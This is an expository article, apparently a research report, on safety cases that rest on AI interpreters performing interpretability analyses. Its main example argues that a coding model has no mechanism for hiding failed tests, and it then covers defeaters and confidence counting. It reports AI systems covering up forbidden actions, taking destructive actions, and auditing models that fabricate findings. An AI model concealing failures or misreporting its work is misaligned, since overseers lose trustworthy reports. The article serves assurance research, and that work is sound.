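# Defeaters and confidence arguments for safety-case steps performed by an AI interpreter

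## Safety cases and the inference steps an AI interpreter performs

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The method formally dates from 1965 in the British nuclear industry, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have taken it up since 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has a research programme on them. Engineers use the broader term "assurance case" for the same kind of argument about any critical property, such as security or reliability.

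A safety case is a tree of claims and evidence. The top claim is a statement about the system and its surroundings that is either true or false. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that a model cannot perform some harmful task. Below the top claim are subclaims, and at the bottom is evidence, which is the record of an observation or experiment, such as a set of test results. An argument step is one inference in this tree, from subclaims or evidence to the claim above them.

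Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, a proposal for stricter assurance cases, work through an example from software testing. Engineers claim that their test process is sound, based on three subclaims: the test procedure is sound, the software they tested is the actual software, and the "oracle", their means of judging whether a test came out right, is sound. The inference holds only if nothing else can spoil a test. This condition is a sideclaim and needs its own evidence. The subclaim about the oracle rests directly on evidence, namely records of how well the oracle did on the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, even slightly, those records don't show how the oracle performs on the changed requirements, and someone has to notice this. Bloomfield and Rushby write that a step from evidence to claim "documents a human assessment" that the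 evidence is persuasive.

### Why safety cases have begun to draw on model internals

In a classical safety case, much of the support comes from design, because engineers built each part to a specification and can say what it does. Lee and colleagues point out that nobody specifies a modern AI model this way. Its capabilities come from training and developers discover them afterwards, so arguments that rely on understanding each component do not fully apply. The remaining evidence is mostly behavioural and covers only the inputs that someone thought to try.

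Behaviour is also becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that AI systems have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. These findings motivate interest in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) stated that such techniques could help build safety cases if they were thorough enough.

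Developers already publish conclusions of this kind. In the system card released with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes trying out several interpretability methods as practical tools in its alignment assessment. In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic states that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. It also states that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive, which transcripts of the model's outputs could not establish on their own.

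### What an AI interpreter does

An AI interpreter is an AI system, usually a language model with tools, that examines the internals of another model, called the target model, and reports what those internals do. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the main techniques. A full investigation runs roughly as follows.

Software first runs the target model on a set of prompts and records its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for each word or word fragment. Two kinds of component produce these activations. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position.

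Single numbers in these lists are hard to read, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features: patterns of activity that go with a concept and that change the related behaviour when someone strengthens or suppresses them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each list of activations *h* as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Its training minimises

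‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where *ĥ* is the reconstruction of *h* and *z* lists how strongly each feature is active. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. A transcoder applies the same idea to a computation. It reads what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out, again by way of a few features.

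The result is a large collection of unnamed features. A language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a short description, the feature label. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to Python code for reading and writing files. In the classical version, a second language model then receives only the label and predicts where the feature will be active in new text. The label's score depends on how well these predictions correlate with the real activations.

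Labels describe what is present in the model. To trace how one feature affects another, researchers build a replacement model, which substitutes more readable components for parts of the target model. The best-known version replaces every MLP with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to their own layer and all later ones. For a single prompt, software copies the attention patterns and scaling factors from the original run and adds a correction at each layer for the transcoder's error. The replacement then reproduces the original's activations exactly on that prompt, and most of the remaining computation is simple addition. The influence of one feature on another is the first feature's strength multiplied by how closely its output, carried forward through the network, matches the pattern the second feature detects. An attribution graph maps these influences from the prompt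 to the answer.

The corrections that make the match exact fill gaps without explaining them. The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot show why the model attended where it did. An exact match therefore does not establish that the graph is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the target model computes and not only what it outputs.

The last stage is the investigation itself, which is increasingly carried out by an agent, a language model that chooses its own next action. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 whose task is to explain individual components of smaller language models. In each round the agent reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses and picks the next experiments. One of its tools, activation patching, replaces a component's output with the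 output it gives on a different prompt and measures how the model's answer changes. The agent continues until it declares a final hypothesis, which took 4.5 rounds and about 14 tool calls per component on average. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents HYVE, an agent that works in a stricter order. HYVE first writes a plan that fixes which result would support the hypothesis and which would refute it, then writes and runs the code, then gives a verdict of "supported" or "refuted". If the verdict is "refuted", it forms a new hypothesis.

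Other agents investigate a whole model. In an example from *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 Anthropic project, the agent used interpretability tools to form a hypothesis that its target recommended bottled water too often, then checked it.

Some interpreters explain activations without first breaking them into features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains one language model to turn activations into text and another to rebuild the activations from that text. Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed, without saying so, that it was being evaluated. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true explanations, although the researchers found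 that the texts became more informative during training and confirmed their case studies by independent methods.

### Calculations and judgments

Every stage of this work involves both calculations, which another team can rerun with the same settings and compare, and judgments that a human researcher would once have made.

| Stage | What software calculates | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
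| Recording | The target model's activations on each prompt | Which prompts represent the intended use |
| Extracting features | The dictionary that minimises the training penalty | How large and how sparse a dictionary to train, and whether its entries are sensible units |
| Labelling | The passages on which a feature is most active; a score for the label | What those passages have in common |
| Tracing | The strength of each link in the graph | Which links to drop, which features to group, what the remaining path amounts to |
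| Investigating | The effect of each intervention | Which hypotheses to test, what would refute them, when to stop |
| Reporting | Summary statistics | Which findings matter and how firmly to state them |

A case from Haklay and colleagues shows the difference between a calculation and a judgment. Human researchers had described one attention head in a small model as a "previous-token head", meaning one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently support this, so the team measured the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in 42% of cases. That percentage is a calculation, but deciding whether it justifies the name is a judgment, and in this case people made the doubtful judgment. Human judgment was already fallible, but handing it to a machine changes who can answer for the result.

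People have handed interpretation work over to AI in stages. Khan and colleagues note that software could already locate the components involved in a behaviour, but explaining them remained largely manual. When language models first began to label features, people still decided which experiments to run, and the model only summarised the output. Agents now choose the experiments as well. Barez and colleagues want people to keep setting the scope, investigating the failures, drawing the conclusions, and checking a random sample of the AI's explanations, for which they suggest 5%. Even then, most labels would enter a safety case without anyone having read the passages behind them.

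### Conclusions that no reviewer inferred

The step from evidence to claim in a safety case was supposed to record that a competent person had examined the evidence and found it persuasive. When an AI interpreter examines the evidence instead, the reviewer has a report but no record of a person's judgement. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a good safety case used to be sufficient proof that its writers understood the system. AI-generated material weakens that proof because it can look coherent even if no one understands the system. Feakins and colleagues use an older term, "paper safety", for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision, and fluent machine-written reports make such documents easier to produce.

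Barrett and colleagues distinguish two ways a decision-maker can justify relying on part of a case. With direct grasp, the person can reconstruct and defend the reasoning unaided. With warranted deference, the person cannot, but knows what role the part plays and has defensible grounds to trust the grasp of those who produced it. Few reviewers will have direct grasp of an argument that depends on thousands of machine-written labels, so deference is the realistic option. It is less clear what would warrant it. A reviewer can ask a human specialist about training and track record, and can cross-examine them. An AI interpreter can answer questions too, but its answers come from the same system whose reliability is in doubt. Evidence of how often inferences of this type turn out to be correct is a stronger warrant.

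Investigators have already met this problem in an easier setting than interpretability. After a swarm of AI agents took part in a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the independent evaluator METR received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) report that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of the transcripts and still doubted whether its AI had told the truth about the AI under study. The setting was easier because METR's staff could open a transcript and read it themselves, whereas activations are lists of numbers that people need a tool to interpret.

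The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) ties each hypothesis to particular tests and numerical results and leaves an audit trail, so a reviewer can retrace what it did. The trail covers only the experiments the agent ran, so someone still has to judge whether it should have run others.

### A claim that a mechanism is absent

Suppose a developer plans to release a model that writes software, runs the tests and tells the user how they went. One hazard is that the model hides a test failure, for instance by deleting the test or reporting a pass. In the safety case, the developer claims that, on a defined set of coding tasks, the target model has no internal mechanism for concealing failed tests. The evidence for this claim is that an AI interpreter searched for such a mechanism and found none.

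The interpreter recorded activations on the tasks, including runs where tests failed. It searched the feature labels for anything related to failure, deception or reporting, and traced attribution graphs from the failed test to the model's closing message. It then intervened on the features that looked suspicious and reported a negative result.

A negative result is harder to check than a positive one. If the interpreter had found a concealment mechanism, engineers could have suppressed it and watched whether the concealment stopped, but a negative result gives them no mechanism to suppress. The developer also cannot settle the matter by asking the target model because, as Barez and colleagues write, a model's own report cannot by itself establish that deceptive reasoning or hidden objectives are absent.

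The claim therefore depends on the search, and the search could have failed in several places:

- The labels have to be right. If the feature that drives concealment carries the label "summaries of test output", the interpreter will pass over it.
- The replacement model has to be faithful. Concealment that works through the choice of what to attend to, or through the part of the computation that the corrections cover, may leave no readable path in the graph.
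- The investigation has to be thorough and its report truthful. An agent may stop early, or write up checks that settled nothing. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, found that under two badly chosen training rewards their auditing model learned to manufacture alarming findings or to narrate conclusions it had not established.

Each of these possible failures is a defeater, a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference could be wrong. A reviewer deciding whether to accept the developer's claim has to ask what could be wrong with each step the interpreter performed, and how much confidence in the claim remains after people have searched and tested for those faults. Confidence here means the probability that the reviewer gives to the claim being true.

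## Writing a machine-performed inference as an explicit argument step

In its shortest form, the developer's argument is that an AI interpreter looked for a concealment mechanism and found none, so there is none. A reviewer can only agree or disagree with this, because it gives no reasons why the interpreter's report supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise the same fault in a published framework for frontier AI, where no argument connects the evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

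Researchers at the University of York brought interpretability into assurance cases before language models began to label features. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, proposed a reusable argument for safety-critical systems. In separate guidance, *Interpretability evaluation*, Ward asks evaluators to judge whether an explanation suits its users and is faithful to the model's workings. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) concluded that explanation methods are valuable in a safety case but not sufficient alone. An AI interpreter adds a further problem because it produces the explanation and also draws the conclusion from it, so the argument has to set out that inference too.

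### Five kinds of step

Assurance 2.0 allows only five kinds of argument step, called blocks. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who use them in argument templates for autonomous systems, report that they came out of an analysis of real safety cases. Applied to the coding model, they look like this:

- **Concretion** makes a vague claim precise. "The model has no mechanism for concealing failed tests" becomes "no part of the model's computation both detects a failed test and makes it less likely that the user learns of it".
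- **Substitution** exchanges a claim about one object for a claim about an equivalent one. A claim about the target model becomes a claim about the replacement model.
- **Decomposition** divides a claim into parts. The model could hide a failure by deleting the test, by reporting a pass, or by leaving the failure out of its closing message.
- **Calculation** derives one value from others. If 400 runs contained a failed test and the interpreter traced 380 of them, it traced 95%.
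- **Evidence incorporation** links an item of evidence to a claim that describes it. The interpreter's log supports the claim that it traced 380 runs.

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain that concretion usually comes near the top of the argument and evidence incorporation at the bottom. Substitutions connect the two, and the argument can branch at any level through a decomposition or a calculation.

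Each step carries a written justification and, in most cases, a sideclaim. The logical relation between them is

sideclaim → (subclaims → parent claim)

which is equivalent to

(sideclaim and subclaims) → parent claim

Logically, a sideclaim is a subclaim, which writers set apart because it has a different purpose. In the decomposition above, the sideclaim is that there are only three ways to hide a failure and that the analysis has covered their combinations. The writer can support a sideclaim with its own argument or declare it an assumption, and a critic can attach a defeater to it.

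Even the concretion step needs a sideclaim that the precise wording covers everything that matters. The words "detects a failed test" keep a feature that merely shortens closing messages from counting as a concealment mechanism. They also exclude a model that never mentions tests at all, although its users would not learn of failures either. Someone has to decide whether that gap is acceptable.

### What a label score measures and what people take it to mean

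Bloomfield and Rushby bring evidence into an argument in two steps. The lower step supports a measured claim about what the evidence is. The upper step, usually a substitution, leads to a useful claim about what the evidence means for safety.

They illustrate the difference with a case from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Damaged planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. But the count included only planes that had returned, so the figures measured how much damage a plane could survive in each place. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised putting armour where there were no holes.

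The same mistake can happen with feature labels. Suppose the interpreter labels a feature "concealing a problem from the user", and the label scores 0.8 on held-out text, which was not used to write the label. The measured claim is that, on 1,000 held-out passages, a scoring model's predictions from the label correlated at 0.8 with the feature's activity in the target model. But the interpreter relies on the useful claim, that the feature represents concealment, when it suppresses the feature, sees no change in the closing messages and rules the feature out. If the feature represents something else, ruling it out provides no evidence about concealment.

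The step between the two claims needs at least these sideclaims:

- **The scorer** understood the label as the developer does. If it treats every mention of a failure as concealment, a feature for error messages could score well.
- **The text sample** included coding runs with failed tests, and near misses such as honest reports of a failure. A sample chosen for strong activity has the same flaw as the count of returning planes, because it leaves out the passages where the feature is weakly active and may respond to something else.
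- **The extracted feature** is a sensible unit. If the target model spreads concealment over several features, suppressing one of them may leave the others to do the work.

Even if all of these hold, the label score does not fully support the useful claim. "Represents concealment" implies that the feature is active when the model conceals something and that this activity contributes to the concealment. Bloomfield and Rushby use a playing card to illustrate the problem with such compound claims. Evidence that a card is an ace supports the claim that it is the ace of hearts, which implies that it is red, but the evidence has no bearing on the card's colour. They therefore require support for every part of a compound claim. The label score supports only the part about activity, so the part about contribution needs evidence from interventions.

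They also want each item of evidence packaged with its provenance. For a label, that would include the versions of the target model and the feature dictionary, the models that wrote and scored the label, their prompts, and the passages they read. A label made for an earlier version of the target model has the same weakness as the test oracle that engineers checked only against old requirements.

### The replacement model and the empty search

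Because the corrections force the replacement model to match the target, a claim that they match is uninformative. It would be better to measure how often the two models predict the same next word with the corrections switched off, and claim agreement in, say, 90% of positions. The useful claim is that any concealment in the target model would appear as a path in the replacement. To infer this from the measured agreement, the developer needs sideclaims that the agreement also holds on runs with failed tests, that the two models reach the same word by the same computation, and that concealment does not work through the attention patterns or the part that the corrections cover.

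Nobody expects a replacement model to be completely accurate. Barrett and colleagues use the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehood" for a simplification that is "true enough" for the decision in hand, and *Understanding* (2026) proposes sideclaims as a place to justify such simplifications. For the coding model, the sideclaim should therefore be that the differences between the replacement and the target do not matter for concealment. This is narrower than a general claim of accuracy and easier to attack. A 10% disagreement about punctuation would be harmless, but the same rate would be serious if the disagreements occurred mostly where the model describes test results.

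The report "nothing found" raises a more basic difficulty, because the developer has only the interpreter's statement that it found nothing. Bloomfield and colleagues divide such evidence into two claims: that the document purports to show something, and that the document is trustworthy. They note that evidence about evidence "could get horribly recursive". An AI interpreter makes this more likely, since a second AI that checks the first one's report only produces another report. The developer can stop the regress with records that ordinary software wrote while the interpreter worked, such as each tool call and its output. Those records should be the basis for the measured claim that the interpreter traced 380 of the 400 failed runs, searched the labels for certain terms, suppressed 12 features, and saw no change in what the model told the user.

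The useful claim, that the replacement model contains no concealment path on these tasks, follows only if the search would have found such a path if one existed. Among other things, the search terms must match the labels that concealment features would carry, and the interventions must be strong enough to show an effect. The most direct support comes from planted-mechanism tests, in which people build a known mechanism into a model and check whether the interpreter finds it.

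Put together, the argument looks as follows. Each claim rests on the one in the row below it.

| Claim | Block that supports it | Sideclaim |
|---|---|---|
| On the task set, the target model has no internal mechanism for concealing failed tests | Concretion | The definition in the next row covers every kind of concealment that matters |
| No part of the target model's computation both detects a failed test and makes it less likely that the user learns of it | Substitution | Any such computation would appear as a path in the replacement model |
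| The replacement model has no path from a failed test to hiding it | Decomposition | Deleting the test, reporting a pass and omitting the failure are the only ways to hide it |
| No path leads to a deleted test, a false pass or an omitted failure (useful claim) | Substitution | The search would have found such a path, and the 20 untraced runs are like the rest |
| The interpreter traced 380 of 400 failed runs and recorded no such path (measured claim) | Evidence incorporation, from the log | The log is complete and belongs to this version of the target model |

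The search relied on the feature labels, so they appear only in the right-hand column, in the argument for the sideclaim that the search would have found a path. The evidence about the replacement model's fit also supports a sideclaim. Most of what the AI interpreter inferred is therefore in the right-hand column, and a reader who follows only the main line of claims will miss it.

### The demand for deductive steps

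In Assurance 2.0, argument steps should be deductive, meaning that the parent claim must be true if the subclaims and the sideclaim are true. In an inductive step, the truth of the subclaims and the sideclaim only makes the parent claim likely. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue that every inductive step "harbors an anonymous doubt", since otherwise it would be deductive.

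The interpreter found no concealment path in the 380 runs it traced, which makes it likely that the 20 untraced runs contain none either. An inductive step could rest on that alone. A deductive step also needs the sideclaim that those 20 are like the rest, which leads a reviewer to ask why the interpreter did not trace them. If the replacement model fitted those runs worst, they are also the runs where a mechanism could most easily go undetected by the tools.

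The premises of an assurance case are only "reasonable or plausible", so its conclusion is too, even when the reasoning is deductive. This style of reasoning is called natural language deductivism. The philosopher Trudy Govier coined the name as a criticism because she thought the approach misrepresented informal argument. Bloomfield and Rushby accept the name and reply that an assurance case is not a debate.

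Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues observe in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011) that inductive arguments typically dominate safety cases. Lee and colleagues argue that AI makes the deductive ideal harder to reach. Developers often have no stable ground truth and compare a system with a baseline or a proxy instead, so their reasoning becomes more inductive and statistical. Lee and colleagues want AI safety cases to also include abductive reasoning, or inference to the best explanation. An interpreter reasons this way when it labels a feature by reading a set of passages and picking the description that best accounts for them.

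The critics are right that rewording such an inference cannot turn it into a proof. A writer can make any step deductive by adding a sideclaim such as "a score of 0.8 is enough to show what a feature represents", but that sideclaim is as doubtful as the original inference and gives a reviewer nothing to check. "The text sample included honest reports of failure" is a much better sideclaim, because a reviewer can check it by reading the sample. Making a step deductive is worthwhile when it produces sideclaims that a reviewer can check.

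The claim itself can also include statistical uncertainty, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend where a case needs explicit numbers. People can't show that all of several thousand labels are right, but by checking a random sample they can support the claim that at least 90% are, at a stated level of statistical confidence. The argument that the mechanism is absent must then explicitly address the up to 10% of labels that may be wrong, since one wrong label could be enough to hide the mechanism.

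Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some steps cannot credibly be deductive. Their rule is "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". They offer three ways to mark a doubtful step: label it inductive, attach a defeater, or add an unsupported subclaim that something may be missing. Their software treats every step as sound until someone attaches a defeater. This default is risky when a machine helped write the case, because a step no one has read looks the same as one a reviewer has accepted.

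### Keeping the reasons for trust in a separate argument

Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues complain that writers of safety cases include anything that might bear on safety, so the arguments ramble and their weaknesses are hard to see. They propose writing two linked arguments instead. The safety argument contains only claims about the system that have a direct role in the causal chain leading to a hazard. The confidence argument contains the reasons to trust the safety argument.

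Assurance claim points connect the two. Each is a mark on a link in the safety argument, and each refers to its own piece of the confidence argument. The coding model's case would need claim points of three kinds:

- **Inference:** why ruling out deleted tests, false passes and omitted failures is enough to rule out concealment.
- **Context:** why the task set represents the intended use, and why the list of ways to hide a failure is the right one.
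- **Evidence:** why the search log deserves trust, and why a search of this kind is suitable for the claim.

For an inference, the writer gives grounds for believing it, identifies the remaining gaps in knowledge, and argues that they are acceptable. A gap may be acceptable because contrary evidence is unlikely to exist, or because the rest of the argument depends little on it. For evidence, the writer makes this case twice, once for trustworthiness and once for appropriateness. Hawkins and colleagues separate the two because trustworthiness is generally easier to argue, and a writer might otherwise argue only for that. For example, a complete log can show that the interpreter ran its search without showing that the search could have found anything.

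In their worked example, a hypothetical insulin pump, one gap is that a word processor might have corrupted the design document. They answer that no one has reported such faults and that tests of the finished pump would reveal a discrepancy anyway. The corresponding gap for the coding model is that the interpreter might have missed a mechanism. Testing is a much weaker answer here because behavioural tests could easily miss the concealment, so the conclusion depends heavily on the search.

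The method has entered standard practice. SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021), which defines the widely used Goal Structuring Notation for drawing safety cases, added claim points in its third version. Feakins and colleagues point out that evidence in this notation is a reference to data, not a claim. A writer who wants to state a measured claim has to add it as a separate goal.

### Comparing the two methods

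Hawkins and colleagues reported from early experience that separating the confidence argument from the main argument made the main argument clearer and shorter. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński (2015), in *Integrating Confidence and Assurance Arguments*, object that separation makes it harder for readers to see both arguments together, so they attach a local confidence argument to the rationale of each step instead. They tried this on a draft infusion-pump safety case with more than 600 elements. Their review found 127 defeaters, partly because the original writers had seldom explained or justified their rules of inference.

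Both methods are hard to apply to large cases. Hawkins and colleagues concede that it may not be possible to defend every assertion in a large case, and they advise starting with those that matter most for reducing risk. Bloomfield and Rushby shorten the case by moving general knowledge into external theories. In their example, a father wants assurance that his son's friend is a safe driver. They would have specialists write a theory about young drivers, which the case could then cite. Similarly, a developer could write one theory of what label scores show, apply it to thousands of labels, and present the scores in the argument as a single body of evidence. Software engineers can cite an established theory of how thoroughly tests exercise a program's code, but there is no equally settled theory for label scores, so the developer would have to defend the theory as well as cite it.

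Each method can also hide doubt. With separate arguments, a decision-maker may read the safety argument and skip the confidence argument. This problem is worse for interpretability because the safety argument may contain only claims about the system, so the label scores, the fit of the replacement model and the thoroughness of the search must go in the confidence argument. In Assurance 2.0, omitting the sideclaims hides doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues often omit them from their templates to save space, but note that a real case would have to state and justify them.

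For machine-performed steps, a mixture of the two seems best. The sideclaims about the labels, the replacement model and the search should stay in the main argument, because the conclusion can fail if any of them is false. Matters that affect many steps in the same way, such as log integrity and the control of model versions, can go into a separate confidence argument. There, reviewers can also check whether lines of argument that appear independent share the same weakness, as Hawkins and colleagues recommend.

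## Kinds of defeater and how each spreads through an argument

A reviewer could doubt the developer's claim about the coding model for several reasons, each of which concerns a different part of the argument and calls for a different response. Another team may have found a concealment mechanism. The activations may have come from the wrong version of the model. Or the reviewer may accept every number in the report but still think that a label score shows little about what a feature does.

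### Where the idea comes from

Philosophers call reasoning defeasible when new information can overturn its conclusion. The standard example is the inference that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. Bloomfield and Rushby credit the notion of a defeater to the philosopher John Pollock, who published on the subject from 1967 and distinguished two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false, such as the discovery that Tweety is a penguin. An undercutting defeater leaves the premise true but makes it a poor reason for the conclusion. If Tweety is a chick of a species that flies, it is still a bird, but that no longer settles whether it can fly.

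The other source is eliminative induction, a method Francis Bacon proposed in 1620. He argued that scientists should establish a general rule by ruling out the reasons it might be false, because even many confirming cases prove little and one counterexample is enough to refute the rule.

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein combined the two ideas in *Eliminative Induction* (2013), continuing work from *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012). They later named their method eliminative argumentation. In this method, confidence in a claim grows as people identify reasons to doubt it and remove them, so a successful test counts only for the particular doubt it removes. If a second run of the AI interpreter, with the same prompts and labels, also finds no concealment mechanism, that removes the doubt that the first run was a fluke, but not the doubt that the labels are wrong.

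### Three types of defeater

To Pollock's two types Goodenough and colleagues added a third, the undermining defeater, which concerns evidence. They start a rebutting or undercutting defeater with "unless" and an undermining one with "but". For the coding model, one of each might read:

- **Rebutting** (the claim is false): "Unless another team, using a different method, has found a component that makes the model less likely to mention failed tests."
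- **Undermining** (the evidence is bad): "But the interpreter recorded the activations from an earlier version of the target model."
- **Undercutting** (the inference fails): "Unless the label score shows when the feature is active but not what it does."

If the rebutting defeater is true, the developer's claim is false. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) lists the possible responses to such counter-evidence. The developer can repair the system, restrict the claim to conditions in which the fault does not occur, or show that the finding was a mistake. Otherwise the developer must accept less confidence.

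The undermining defeater gives no information about the current model. The developer can record the activations again from the right version, and the rest of the argument may then hold without changes.

The undercutting defeater is the easiest to overlook, because every statement in the report can be correct. Goodenough's example is static analysis, in which software inspects a program's code for errors without running it. The tool may work perfectly and find no errors in a program that is still unreliable, because such tools cannot detect timing errors or mistakes in the requirements. Running the tool again would not help, because answering an undercutting defeater requires a different kind of evidence. For the same reason, scoring a feature label on another thousand passages would not answer an undercutting defeater.

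A defeater's type depends on where in the argument the doubt applies. A wrong label rebuts the claim that the label is right, and higher in the argument it undercuts the inference that there is no mechanism because the search found none.

### Counting the doubts that people have removed

Goodenough and colleagues write confidence in a claim as *i*|*n*, read as "*i* out of *n*", where *n* is the number of reasons identified for doubting the claim and *i* is how many of them have been removed.

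Their worked example is the claim that the key markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. An expert review found no ambiguities, and logs show no user errors. This evidence leaves six doubts. The reviewers may have looked at an old design or followed a poor procedure. The logs may be inaccurate, and there may have been too few trials to expose a problem. The users may have been untypical, and the conditions of use may have been untypical too. The engineers remove the first four doubts but not the last two, so confidence in the claim is 4|6.

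This does not mean that the claim has a 67% chance of being true. 0|6 would mean that nobody had yet removed a doubt, whereas a probability of zero would mean that the claim was certainly false. 2|4 also cannot be simplified to 1|2, because it records four doubts, not two.

The notation comes from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who meant something stricter by it, as Graydon (2016) explains in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*. His example was the zoologist Karl von Frisch's research into whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch checked whether bees would return to a source of sugar on a piece of blue card, then varied its shape, smell and other properties in case one of those explained their behaviour better. Cohen put such tests in a fixed order, beginning with the circumstances most likely to expose a false hypothesis, and each test included the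 variations of all the earlier ones. In his notation, *i* is the last test that the hypothesis passed. A hypothesis that passes the fourth test has more support than one that gets no further than the third, but nobody can say how much more. These numbers are ranks, so adding or averaging them makes no sense.

Goodenough and colleagues dropped the fixed order and counted doubts instead. Graydon objects mainly that doubts differ in importance. Suppose a claim about software rests on a test report. The engineers may have tested the wrong version, or random memory errors in the word processor may have corrupted the report. Removing either doubt gives 1|2, although the first would make the evidence worthless and the second is almost absurd. The count also depends on how finely an analyst divides the doubts. Graydon cites an example from Goodenough and colleagues' own work in which the same gap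 in test coverage scores 1|2 or 3|4, depending on whether the analyst counts paths through the program or blocks of code. A reviewer of feature labels could likewise list "the text sample was unsuitable" as one doubt or as five.

Goodenough and colleagues knew that some doubts matter more than others, but they reply that the total matters little, that readers should look at the doubts that remain, and that developers would not pad the list with trivial ones. Graydon answers that two honest analysts can still divide the same uncertainty differently, and reports finding no study showing that the count's benefits outweigh its potential to mislead. *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) still describes the count's usefulness as uncertain.

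The count also omits any doubt that nobody has listed. A claim at 6|6 drops to 6|7 when someone thinks of a new objection, even though the system hasn't changed. For the keypad, "four out of six" is useful mainly because it points the reader to the two open questions about users and conditions of use.

### True, false and unsupported

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) sets out rules for working out which parts of an argument a doubt affects, which a count does not show. Under these rules, every claim is true, false or unsupported. A claim is unsupported if the argument for it is incomplete, or if someone has challenged it and the challenge is unsettled.

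The values start at the bottom of the argument and spread upward:

- An assumption that the writer has justified is true. A claim with nothing beneath it is unsupported.
- A measured claim is true if the evidence for it is present. The rule does not cover the quality of the evidence, which people have to judge.
- A useful claim depends on how well the evidence distinguishes between the claim and its opposite. One measure of this is log [P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | ¬*C*)], which compares the probability of the evidence *E* if the claim *C* is true with its probability if *C* is false. If the result is strongly positive, the claim is true. If it is near zero, the claim is unsupported, and if it is strongly negative, the claim is false. People can apply the measure informally, without numbers.
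- In every other kind of step, the parent claim is true if all its subclaims and its sideclaim are true. Otherwise it is unsupported.

Defeaters then change these values. Most are exploratory defeaters, which raise a concern about some part of the argument without necessarily contradicting it. A reviewer can attach one to a claim, a step or an item of evidence. It affects the claim it is attached to or, if it is attached to a step or to evidence, the claim directly above. If the defeater's own claim is true or unsupported, the affected claim becomes unsupported, whatever other support it has. If the defeater's own claim is false, the defeater has no effect. Even a vague note such as "something is missing here" is therefore enough to reopen a finished case until someone looks into it.

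An exact defeater is the precise negation of the claim it points to. The claim is therefore false when the defeater is true, true when the defeater is false, and unsupported when the defeater is unsupported. The writer has to mark a defeater as exact because the software does not interpret the wording of claims. When Bloomfield and colleagues published these rules, their software did not yet implement reasoning with false claims.

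A true exploratory defeater leaves a claim unsupported rather than false, for two reasons. First, the defeater may not contradict the claim. Second, each step further up has the form "if *A*, then *B*", and it doesn't follow from this that if *A* is false, *B* is false. Logicians call that mistake denying the antecedent. In the coding model's case, one step is that if the search would have found a concealment path, and it found none, then there is none. If the search was careless and would have missed such a path, the developer loses this reason to believe that there is none. But it doesn't follow that a path exists, because a careless search of a harmless model would also find nothing.

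Bloomfield and colleagues concede that doubt could also spread downward, but they chose upward spread because no calculation can settle which part of a challenged argument needs repair. If someone challenges the definition of concealment near the top of the case, the rules leave the claims below it marked true, even though all the work below may have addressed the wrong question. A reader therefore has to check below a defeater as well as above it.

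### Following one defeater to the top claim and back

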